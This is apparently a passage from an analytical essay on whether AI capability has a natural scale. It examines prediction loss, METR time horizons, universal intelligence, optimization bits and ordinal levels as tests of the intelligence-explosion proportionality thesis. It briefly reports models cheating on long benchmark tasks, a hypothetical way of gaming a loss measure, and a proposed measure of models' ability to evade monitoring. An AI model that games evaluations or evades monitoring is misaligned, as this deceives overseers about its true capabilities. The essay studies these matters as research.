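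Another drawback is that companies can change a model's measured loss by changing how they train it or format the test. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it would assign zero probability to any token containing that letter, and a single such token in the test would make its average loss infinite. That trick would be easy to spot, but detecting a subtler one might require an auditor with access to the training methods and data. It may also be unclear whether a company is cheating at all if it trains a model for something other than predicting the next token.

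The remaining drawback is that if companies agreed to limit only pretraining, Kaplan expects they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path". He proposes combining measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others, and The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that Kaplan also raises the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the companies. Of the three measures, the speed-up of AI research is closest to what the proportionality thesis is about.

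### Progress at a fixed loss

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, November 2026) estimates how much of the recent improvement in the abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download, came without a change in loss. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured the loss of each one's base model, the version before later training, adjusting for differences in how the models split text into tokens. A linear formula using that loss and the model's release date explained 90% of the variation in the finished models' ECI scores.

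According to the formula, models with the same loss gain 6.9 ECI points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models gained 13.3 points a year overall. The first rate is 52% of the second, with an interval of 35% to 75%. If the result applied more widely, capping the loss would slow progress by about half at most.

The result barely changes when Ivanov measures loss on web pages or miscellaneous text instead of code. This partly answers another of Ord's criticisms, that OpenAI's graph exaggerates progress because recent models train more on code. But the estimate uses only 19 models, and restricting it to a single developer's models can change it considerably, although 52% stays within the margins of error. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading closed models, especially under a cap that left companies with no other way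 to improve. The 52% is a ratio of two speeds on the ECI, so changing the index's zero or unit would not affect it. Widening the gaps between scores at the top of the index could, because the 19 models and the best open-weight models are at different levels.

The timing of the recent accelerations also suggests that loss misses a large part of progress. On the ECI, progress sped up in 2024 with the first reasoning models, while OpenAI's loss stayed nearly flat until 2026. Epoch AI cautions that it found the acceleration mostly on measures of mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well, so the speed-up may have been less general than it looks. Still, no smooth rescaling of loss could shift the change in its trend from 2026 to 2024.

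Loss might work better as a threshold than as a scale of multiples, because whether a model has passed 0.76 on OpenAI's code doesn't depend on where the floor is. But it is hard to know what capabilities a threshold represents. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss, so the link between 0.76 and new mathematics was only observed afterwards. The capabilities at a given loss may also change over time. If Ivanov's estimate holds for OpenAI's models, one with a loss of 0.76 in 2028 will score about 14 points higher on the ECI than one with the same loss in 2026. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build still more capable systems under a cap on loss.

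## The length of task a model can complete

Since March 2025, METR has rated models by the length of task they can complete, measured by how long the task takes a professional. It calls the length that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, the model's time horizon. A time horizon of five hours on software tasks is much easier to picture than a loss of 0.76, from which few people could guess what a model can do.

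### From timed professionals to a time horizon

METR times people on 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these people as skilled professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience, who work as fast as they can. About four people typically attempt each task, and METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that METR had no usable measurements for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

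Each model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of human time in place of the difficulty of a test question:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂t.

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, and α and β are numbers fitted to each model. At a 50% chance the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). Suppose a model has even odds on two-hour tasks, and its odds double each time the task length halves. Its odds are 2 to 1 on one-hour tasks and 4 to 1, or 80%, on half-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes.

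A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

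Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, a model can do at least as well on every task and still get a shorter time horizon. METR (2026) warns that doing better on very long tasks can lower a model's 80% time horizon. Lewis reports that if one edits the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds at all the short tasks it failed, its 50% time horizon falls by about 25%, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% sooner. The time horizon may therefore sometimes fail even to rank models correctly.

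### The trend and the shortage of long tasks

In 2025 METR estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In 2026 it estimated a doubling time of about 129 days for models released after 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The older rate multiplies the time horizon by about 3.3 a year, and the newer one by about seven.

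METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the update's main figures. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months (about 110 days). This is within the earlier interval, so it is not clear evidence of a further speed-up.

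Individual time horizons are much less certain than the trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the uncertainty to the model being able to complete nearly all the tasks in the set. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. METR (2026) added longer tasks in January, but had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update includes even longer tasks, but most of their human times are estimates.

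There are so few long tasks that one or two extra successes could raise a model's time horizon considerably. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the models of the time. Cheating is also a problem. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had been scored as successes.

### Real multiples of human time

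Like compute, the time a human takes on a task has a true zero, and one amount can meaningfully be called twice another. Unlike compute, which is an input, the time horizon measures what a model can do. If every model designed a successor with double its own time horizon, both versions of the proportionality thesis would be true on this scale.

Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people have little effect on the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in those estimates included. A plausible systematic error could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every time horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same, as it would if the unit of time changed.

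An error that grows with difficulty would be more serious. If METR happened to time stronger professionals on the harder tasks, those tasks would look too short, and the best models' time horizons would be too low. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR. As with effective compute, though, an error that only raised every time horizon to the same power would not affect whether the ratio version of the thesis is true.

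Nguyen and Fithian found a distortion that is harder to dismiss. They estimated how difficult each task is for AI from the results of 26 models, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Equal multiples of human time are therefore not always equal steps in what a model has to be able to do. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

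### Whether the exponential belongs to the tasks

Lewis objects that the exponential growth in the time horizon may come from the way tasks vary in length. The share of METR's tasks that the best models solve has risen roughly linearly, with a change in slope around 2024. Each additional 6 percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon. The table applies that rule to METR's figures.

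| Model | Time horizon in minutes | Minutes added | Doublings added | Approximate gain in share of tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 137 | 133 | 5.1 | 31 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 293 | 156 | 1.1 | 7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 | 426 | 1.3 | 8 points |

The time horizon rose by 426 minutes from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, more than the 293 minutes gained from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. Measured by the share of tasks solved, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is about a quarter of the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Lewis finds it absurd that one new version of a model could be a greater advance than all earlier progress combined, and concludes that ability cannot be proportional to the time horizon.

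The comparison is fragile, as Lewis partly concedes. On the 80% time horizon, the increase from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is only 40% of the previous total. At the lower end of Cotra's interval, Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 318 minutes, just 25 more than Opus 4.5. But the absurdity doesn't depend on these two models, because whenever a quantity more than doubles, the latest increase exceeds the previous total. This seems harmless for transistors, since we are only counting them. It seems strange for time horizons only if we take them to measure ability.

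Lewis also proposes a reason why the two scales differ. Suppose the time a person needs for a task is proportional to 10^(difficulty − ability). A task one unit harder then takes ten times as long, and a person one unit more able finishes any task in a tenth of the time. If models handle tasks one unit harder each year, their time horizon grows tenfold a year, although the difficulty they can handle rises by equal steps. Studies of human test-takers support this picture. Completion times are spread roughly evenly around their average on a logarithmic scale, and differences in ability tend to multiply them.

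On this account, a task's length depends on who is timed doing it. METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as paid outsiders at tasks taken from the maintenance of METR's own code, so those tasks would be about a tenth as long if measured by the engineers' times.

Human completion times are also a poor measure of superintelligence. Lewis puts the time horizon of the people METR timed at about 1.5 hours, because they also often fail at long tasks. A hundred times that is 150 hours, or less than four working weeks. If GPT-6 Astra is at 40 hours and the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, models will pass 150 hours in about seven months. Few people would accept a 150-hour time horizon as enough to show that a machine is as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice.

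The ratio version of the thesis could still be true. If the logarithm of the time horizon rises linearly with ability, the ratio version applied to time horizons is the same claim as the additive version applied to ability.

### The reply that labour is paid by the hour

Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that can take over tasks twice as long might be worth about twice as much. Lewis finds this defence of time as the right scale only a little help. Time horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, but METR's studies of programmers found effects ranging from a 20% slowdown to a 20% speed-up, and those results carry many caveats.

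Hourly pay also works differently from a time horizon. An employer pays as much for a thousand one-hour jobs as for one thousand-hour job. But METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share them out. A model with a time horizon of one hour could still do a vast amount of paid work.

Real work is also harder for models than METR's tidy tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives those internal horizons as about 16 minutes and nine minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. The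 slower growth matters more for the proportionality thesis than a constant gap would, since dividing every time horizon by 33 only changes the unit. If it continues, the growth rate will depend on whether one measures tidy tasks or real ones.

### How a finite ability could have an infinite time horizon

A ten-year project may not need any skills beyond those a one-year project needs. People get through long projects by making plans, keeping notes and correcting mistakes. A system that did all this well enough might succeed at tasks of any length that people can complete, so its time horizon would be infinite even though its ability was finite.

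A simple model of errors shows how this could happen. If a system fails at 1% of the steps in a task and can never recover, its chance of finishing drops to 50% at about 69 steps. At a failure rate of 0.1%, that takes about 693 steps. If the system catches and repairs every mistake, its chance of finishing never drops to 50%, however long the task is.

Suppose that a time horizon in hours equals 100/(10 − a), where a is ability on some other scale. If ability rises by one unit a year from 5, the time horizon goes from 20 hours to 25, 33, 50 and 100, then becomes infinite when ability reaches 10. Its yearly growth rate rises from 25% to 100%. So a time horizon can grow faster than exponentially even when ability is not accelerating.

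Ability could even be growing more slowly with each new model. If each one halved the remaining distance to 10, like the machines in the halving line, the time horizon would double every time, and METR's graph would still show exponential growth.

Nguyen and Fithian's flat region is a small example of the same effect. Between 2 and 30 minutes, a slight gain in ability greatly increases the length of task a model can complete. They warn that the relationship between time and difficulty could flatten or steepen again on longer tasks. If it flattened permanently, any model that could handle that level of difficulty would have an infinite time horizon.

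Models may someday have an infinite time horizon, which gives forecasters a reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth, because exponential growth would keep the horizon finite on every date. For instance, if the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 70 months. The AI Futures Project used a faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence.

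Early evidence went against the *AI 2027* curve, which required an 80% time horizon of about four hours by the end of 2025. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gave METR's 80% time horizon for GPT-5 as 25 minutes, and a commenter replied that this was strong evidence against the curve. METR also found that an exponential fitted its data much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. But that comparison used data only up to March 2025, and the estimated doubling time has since become shorter.

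The shorter doubling times may have other causes. A comment on *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning from a low base, which would give a one-time boost. Lewis suspects an artefact like the one he proposes for the ECI, because METR's task set combines a group of very short tasks with a group of longer ones that may separate models more sharply.

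The argument from infinity also assumes that length is the only obstacle. For its November update, METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its researchers could use, and its staff found none of the results good enough. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came closest. If long projects depend on the kind of judgement this task requires, better planning and error correction alone will not make the time horizon infinite.

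Even an infinite time horizon would cover only tasks that the people used to set the scale can eventually finish. Lewis asks how long an average physicist would have needed to discover general relativity in 1915. If no amount of time would have been enough, the task has no length on a scale based on average physicists, even though Einstein completed it. So two machines could both have infinite time horizons while only one could make such a discovery.

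## Whether theory could supply a natural scale

Researchers can measure benchmark scores, prediction loss and time horizons, but that doesn't establish how they relate to intelligence. A mathematical definition would start from intelligence itself, and if it were exact, it might also determine how far apart two levels of intelligence are.

### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment responds to them with observations and rewards. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, it should always guess one head. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice and change its guess.

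Their formula for the universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, which lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Legg and Hutter base this weighting on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their focus on performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

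Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Researchers could estimate the score by testing an agent in a random sample of environments, but Legg and Veness (2011) warn in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test is not straightforward.

No agent can score above 1 on this scale, because the weights add up to no more than 1 and so do the rewards in each environment. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible environment, judges how likely each one is given its simplicity and the evidence so far, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. If a system scores 0.2, nothing can be more than five times as intelligent. A line of machines that starts at 0.1 and gains 10% per generation can do so for at most 24 generations. Equal steps would also eventually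 exceed 1, so neither version of the proportionality thesis can hold indefinitely on this scale, whatever the machines are like.

The zero is also badly placed for claims about multiples. The lowest score goes to an agent that avoids reward as skilfully as AIXI seeks it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, therefore consider it natural to choose weights that give a random agent the middle score of 1/2. With those weights, no system could be even twice as intelligent as a random agent.

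The scale's maximum, AIXI's score, need not stop programs from improving. No computer program can be AIXI, but Leike and Hutter prove that programs can come as close to its score as one likes, for instance by storing a table of AIXI's first moves. For every program there is therefore a better one. Unless physical limits prevented it, a series of improving programs could in principle surpass any given program while its scores approached the maximum.

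The scores are also a poor guide to design ability. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments need programs longer than 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the ones that don't. If an environment in which the agent must design a computer takes 1,000 bits to describe, perfect performance there adds less than 10⁻³⁰¹ to the score. Legg and Hutter accept a similar result for chess. On their measure, Deep Blue is less intelligent than a very basic learning program, because the latter can exploit simple patterns in many environments.

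### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so applying the formula requires choosing a reference machine. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. This change is negligible when K measures the complexity of long strings of data, but an environment's weight halves with every bit of K, so a difference of 100 bits can change the weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of machine could alter how agents compare, but expected it to matter little for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple.

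Leike and Hutter show how much the choice of reference machine can matter. They describe an environment in which one first action brings the maximum reward forever and another brings no reward at all. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. An agent that starts with the right action scores above 0.999, and one that starts with the wrong action scores below 0.001, however clever it is afterwards. If AIXI starts with the wrong action, it scores near the bottom. A similar construction puts any program, even one that does nothing, close to the top. So the reference machine can change the order of agents as well as the distances between them.

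These machines are contrived, and a defender of the measure could insist on a natural machine, but nobody has found one. Leike and Hutter discuss an attempt to weight machines by how easily they imitate one another, which failed because the weights it needed do not exist. Another idea is to allow only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, using short programs, but someone would still have to choose the standard machine.

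### Explosions of speed and of intelligence

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) applies this theory to Chalmers's argument, which in Hutter's view "cleverly circumvents" the problem of defining intelligence. Much of the paper separates intelligence from speed. Speed has a true zero and meaningful multiples, so an explosion of speed has a clear meaning. If computing speed doubles every two years and machines take over the research, the next doubling takes two years, the one after that one year, then six months, and so on. Speed would become infinite after four years if physics allowed it, but Hutter doubts that it does.

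If a society of simulated people and their simulated surroundings were sped up together, the simulated people would notice only that the world outside was slowing down. People outside would see activity too fast to follow, and eventually what looked like random noise. Speed would explode, but neither group would experience an explosion of intelligence. Chalmers assumes that faster hardware does not make a system more intelligent, which excludes this case from his argument.

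Speeding up only the agents would give them more time to think between observations, which should improve their decisions, but there may be a limit to how much they can do with the same information. Tic-tac-toe has an obvious limit, because no amount of computation improves on perfect play. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but in practice programs can only approach it. Hutter notes that measuring by closeness to perfection could make a chess program's intelligence infinite on a definite date. He finds the original bounded scale more plausible because small gains on it remain small, but which gains count as small is a judgement that does not follow from the theory.

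Hutter also doubts that humans are near the top of the universal intelligence scale, but cannot rule it out. Even among agents near the top, a tiny lead in score might decide which ones survive, as a fraction of a second can decide a race.

### Optimization power in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) defines a different quantity, the power to steer the world towards preferred outcomes. Measuring it requires a ranking of the possible outcomes and a way to count them, so that one can find the fraction that are at least as good as the outcome the system achieved. The system's optimization power in bits is the number of times one would have to halve the full set of outcomes to reach that fraction. An outcome in the best 1 in 1,024 represents 10 bits, and one in the best 1 in 1,048,576 represents 20.

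The 20-bit outcome is twice the 10-bit one in bits, but 1,024 times as rare. Both comparisons are meaningful. Two independent 10-bit outcomes together make a 20-bit outcome, so bits add up as lengths do. Rarity is the average number of random guesses needed to do as well, which is 1,024 for 10 bits and more than a million for 20. If every machine in a line achieves 10 bits more than its designer, the additive version of the proportionality thesis is true of bits and the ratio version is true of rarity. Yudkowsky takes the logarithm because most optimization produces outcomes so improbable that the raw numbers are unwieldy. That is a good reason to use bits, but it doesn't show that intelligence doubles when the bits do.

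The number of bits also depends on how one counts outcomes. Suppose a designer picks the only good design out of eight, which is 3 bits. If the good design comes in seven colours and each colour counts as a separate outcome, 7 of the 14 outcomes are good and the same choice is 1 bit.

Readers of *Measuring Optimization Power* raised further problems. One compared two tasks, each requiring ten million binary digits. In the first, neighbouring digits must always differ, and in the second, the digits must play as a pleasant song. Only two sequences solve the first task, so it earns more bits than the song, even though a few lines of code can solve it. Yudkowsky replied that it looks easy only because people see the short program at once, and that someone guessing blindly would find it harder than the song. That is true, but machine designers do not guess blindly. Another reader imagined an AI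 whose only goal is that a coin should not land heads. Even if it vaporised the coin and searched the universe to make sure, it would earn only about one bit.

*How to measure optimisation power* adds that bits measure how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is, so a design that is ten thousand bits harder to find could be only slightly better. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" rather than as the bits achieved in a single field. This definition leaves open how to weigh one field against another and how to account for the resources a system uses.

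### Levels of intelligence beyond the finite numbers

Intelligence may not fit on a scale of ordinary numbers. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Samuel Alexander proposes a measure with infinite levels. The agent has no body or surroundings, and spends eternity stating every mathematical fact it knows. Its intelligence depends on how large an ordinal it can recognise. Ordinals continue the counting numbers past infinity. The smallest infinite ordinal, ω, comes after 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite numbers, and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω·2.

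Computer programs can stand for ordinals. A program that prints nothing stands for 0, a program that prints that program stands for 1, and so on. Someone who spots the pattern can write a program that prints all of these programs, one after another, without end, and that program stands for ω. Writing programs for larger ordinals requires spotting patterns among patterns, and Alexander conjectures that each such step takes more intelligence than the last. An agent's level is the smallest ordinal above all those for which it knows a program.

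These levels have an order but no natural multiples. No ordinal is 10% larger than ω. Doubling is ambiguous, because two copies of ω placed end to end make ω·2, while ω copies of 2 make only ω. An agent that rises from level 0 to level 5 also gets no closer to ω, since the remaining distance is still ω.

Chalmers's argument assumes that repeating a fixed gain eventually passes any target. This is true of ordinary numbers, but machines at levels 1, 2, 3 and so on never reach ω. In Alexander's example, a master agent designs better and better agents forever, all of them less intelligent than the master. One could give levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 the numbers 0, 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8, and put ω at 1, but steps that had been equal would then shrink as the numbers approached 1.

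Alexander also uses the measure to argue against an intelligence explosion. Suppose a designer knows its creation's code and that everything the creation asserts about mathematics is true. The designer can write a program that lists every ordinal program the creation recognises. The designer knows that this program stands for an ordinal larger than all of them, and is therefore at a higher level than its creation. If designers normally have this knowledge, f(x) is always below x and machines get worse with each generation. Even someone who rejects the measure has to accept a related theorem, that there is no infinite chain of such agents in which each knows the code and the truthfulness of the next.

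The argument assumes that the designer knows all the machine's mathematical assertions will be true. A company that trains a neural network does not know this, even though it has a complete copy of the network. The argument also gives the designer unlimited time to run the machine's code and learn whatever it would say, whereas an engineer builds a better machine to get answers sooner. Alexander considers the objection that a machine can learn things after its designer has finished it, and replies that at any time it will have made only finitely many observations, which someone could report to the designer. But he accepts an exception for collaboration. If two designers each write part of a machine and keep their part secret from the other, neither knows the whole code, and the machine could be more intelligent than both.

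### What rankings alone can show

Additive conjoint measurement, which R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey introduced in 1964, tests whether an attribute is a quantity. It starts from a ranking of results that depend on two factors, and needs no numbers. For machine design, the factors could be the designer's ability and the time it has, and the ranking would order the machines it builds from worst to best.

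Take three AI systems, A, B and C. If C designs a better machine than B in one hour, C must also design a better one in 100 hours. A further condition, double cancellation, concerns trade-offs between ability and time. Suppose that A with 10 hours does at least as well as B with one hour, and B with 100 hours does at least as well as C with 10. Then A with 100 hours must do at least as well as C with one hour. This follows if the result depends on ability plus the contribution of time. Writing a, b and c for the abilities and t for the contribution of time, we have

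a + t₁₀ ≥ b + t₁ and b + t₁₀₀ ≥ c + t₁₀.

Adding these inequalities and cancelling the common terms gives a + t₁₀₀ ≥ c + t₁. If C's design relies on an idea that A would never have, the condition fails, and no scale of ability can simply be added to a scale of time.

The theory also requires that enough small gaps in ability always add up to more than any large one, which is false of Alexander's levels. Ability and time must vary finely enough for a change in one to offset a change in the other. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* explains that if all the conditions hold, the rankings determine an interval scale for both ability and time. The paper adds that the simplest form of item response theory is arguably an example of this kind of measurement. An interval scale is enough for the additive version of the thesis.

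Even so, the rankings cannot show whether ability and time add or multiply, because any result that depends on a + t depends equally on e^a × e^t. Physics has the same ambiguity. An object's mass is its volume times its density, and the logarithm of its mass is the sum of their logarithms. Volume seems more natural than its logarithm because pouring two separate litres together gives two litres, but putting two equally intelligent machines side by side does not make one machine that is twice as intelligent. Conjoint measurement could therefore establish that successive gains are equal without settling whether they are equal amounts or equal percentages.

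*Additive conjoint measurement and the resistance toward falsifiability in psychology* says that human cognitive abilities may not be quantities, and that these conditions may be too strict for practical testing. But it argues that if abilities are quantities, test results should satisfy the conditions once random errors are under control. Researchers could control those errors more easily for AI than for people, because they can run the same model on the same task thousands of times.

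### Strange intelligence

A more basic reason to expect the conditions to fail is that two systems may rank differently on different tasks, and if they do, they have no fixed places on a single line. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that AI systems combine superhuman ability at some tasks with errors that few humans would make. For example, an image classifier may mislabel a picture after a change too small for people to see. They compare this with optical illusions, which people don't take as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

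Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. But they see no principled way to weigh those goals and environments against each other. One formula might give a system a score of 3.56, and another, about as plausible, would give a very different result. They point out that without an axis on which to order intelligences, intelligence can't be what grows exponentially.

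Universal intelligence tries to supply weights for combining performance across tasks, but those weights depend on the choice of reference machine, which supports the objection that the scale isn't natural. Weights would be unnecessary if each machine did at least as well as its predecessor at everything, but Leike and Hutter prove that this is impossible across all computable environments. Whenever two agents behave differently, some environment rewards what one does and punishes the other. One machine can therefore surpass another at everything only within a chosen set of tasks.

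Within such a set, current AI systems fit a single ranking better than the objection suggests. The Epoch Capabilities Index assigns each system one level of capability, and these levels account for most of the variation in benchmark scores. But those systems resemble one another and people chose the tasks, so the result gives little reason to expect the same axis to suit humans, bats and machines of some future design.

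### How temperature got its scale

Temperature once had no agreed scale either. Early thermometers used the expansion of a liquid. Their makers marked the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the distance between them evenly, but the readings depended on the liquid. When a mercury thermometer reads 50 degrees, an alcohol one reads about 44 and a water one about 26. Physicists would already have needed a reliable thermometer to find out which liquid expanded evenly.

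The philosopher Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how physicists escaped this circularity. In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, and found that air thermometers agreed best. Thermodynamics then provided a definition that did not depend on any material. The ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat an ideal engine takes in at the higher temperature to the heat it gives out at the lower one. This definition gave temperature a true zero and made it meaningful to say that one temperature is twice another. Physicists then used thermodynamics to correct the air thermometers that had helped them develop it.

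Thermodynamics permits more than one temperature scale. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had proposed another scale, on which an ideal engine gets the same work from a given amount of heat for every degree the heat falls. In modern terms that scale is the logarithm of the later one, and it has no lowest temperature. The later scale agrees closely with air thermometers and makes the gas laws simpler. A theory of intelligence might likewise leave researchers to choose between a scale and its logarithm, and so between the ratio and additive versions of the thesis.

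According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*, Chang also holds that new ways of measuring can extend a concept to new domains. Mercury thermometers don't work below mercury's freezing point, yet physicists learned to measure much lower temperatures. Researchers might similarly extend the concept of intelligence beyond the human range, which IQ doesn't cover.

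### Whether AI could follow the same path

AI research already has regularities that a theory could build on, such as the scaling laws relating prediction loss to compute. Researchers can also copy, reset and alter AI systems, which psychologists cannot do with people. Effective compute depends on a reference method, much as an early thermometer depended on its liquid, but the choice of method seldom affects the ratio version of the thesis. A theory might one day replace the reference method with an ideal learner, as thermodynamics replaced mercury with an ideal engine.

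But temperature had advantages that intelligence lacks. Different thermometers gave different distances between temperatures, but they rarely differed on which of two objects was hotter. Measures of AI can rank systems differently. GPT-4.5, for example, predicts text better than o3 but scores lower on an index of overall capability. Objects left in contact also reach the same temperature, so physicists can test whether two temperatures are equal without a thermometer. Nothing comparable happens when two intelligent systems meet. Water freezes at the same temperature year after year, whereas benchmark designers keep replacing their tests as models improve. Thalos argues that, in an important sense, showing that a quantity is measurable on a given scale comes before theorising about it. If so, a theory of intelligence could not supply the scale without evidence of this kind.

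The success of thermodynamics also depended on the discovery that all ideal engines working between the same two temperatures are equally efficient, whatever they are made of. The choice of engine therefore does not affect the scale. Universal intelligence would need a similar result for reference machines, and Leike and Hutter's proofs rule one out unless someone can justify excluding the machines they constructed.

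## Chalmers's argument without intelligence: self-amplifying capacities

If intelligence has no natural scale, and may not even be a single property, one response is to argue from a narrower ability. Chalmers does this in a section of *The Singularity* titled "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence". His argument requires an ability that machines can use to build other machines with more of that ability, and a connection between it and the abilities people care about.

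### Why intelligence might not be the right quantity

Many psychologists believe that humans have a general intelligence, called g. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in their scores. Other researchers deny that this factor is a real property. As Chalmers describes their view, there are many ways to evaluate a thinking system, and there is no special reason to call any one of them "intelligence".

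Even if g is real, it may exist only in humans. Abilities that correlate in people might not correlate in machines, which can have very different designs. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for a similar pattern in the benchmark scores of 39 AI models. The scores on eight benchmarks all correlated positively with one another. On a set of four benchmarks, a single factor explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. The first percentage comes from eight models and the second from four, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

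The new argument is meant to work whichever side is right about g. Even Thorstad, who rejects the intelligence explosion, grants that its defenders may be able to argue for it without relying on general intelligence.

### A capacity that amplifies itself and a capacity people care about

Chalmers replaces intelligence with cognitive capacities, which are specific abilities that we can compare between systems. His argument uses two, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that increases in G bring proportionate or greater increases in the ability to create systems with G. H is a capacity people care about, and large enough increases in G bring increases in H.

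In Chalmers's example, G is programming ability and H is some specific reasoning ability. People can plausibly write programs that are better programmers than they are, and those programs could write better ones in turn. If better programmers also tend to be better at the reasoning task, that reasoning ability will explode too. The argument doesn't require better reasoners to be better at building reasoners.

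The argument depends on H because most of what people hope for or fear from an explosion is not self-amplifying. Chalmers mentions the capacities to do science, create weapons, take over the world, bring about world peace and be happy. Each of these will explode only if it is correlated with a self-amplifying capacity, and he considers that question separately for each one. He finds the correlation more plausible for science than for happiness.

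In the original argument, intelligence played both roles. That argument also relied on correlations between intelligence and other capacities, because people care about superintelligence mainly for what it could do. A measure of intelligence might correlate well with the ability to calculate but less well with wisdom. In Hutter's summary of Chalmers's reasoning, if many capacities correlated with intelligence might explode, intelligence might explode too.

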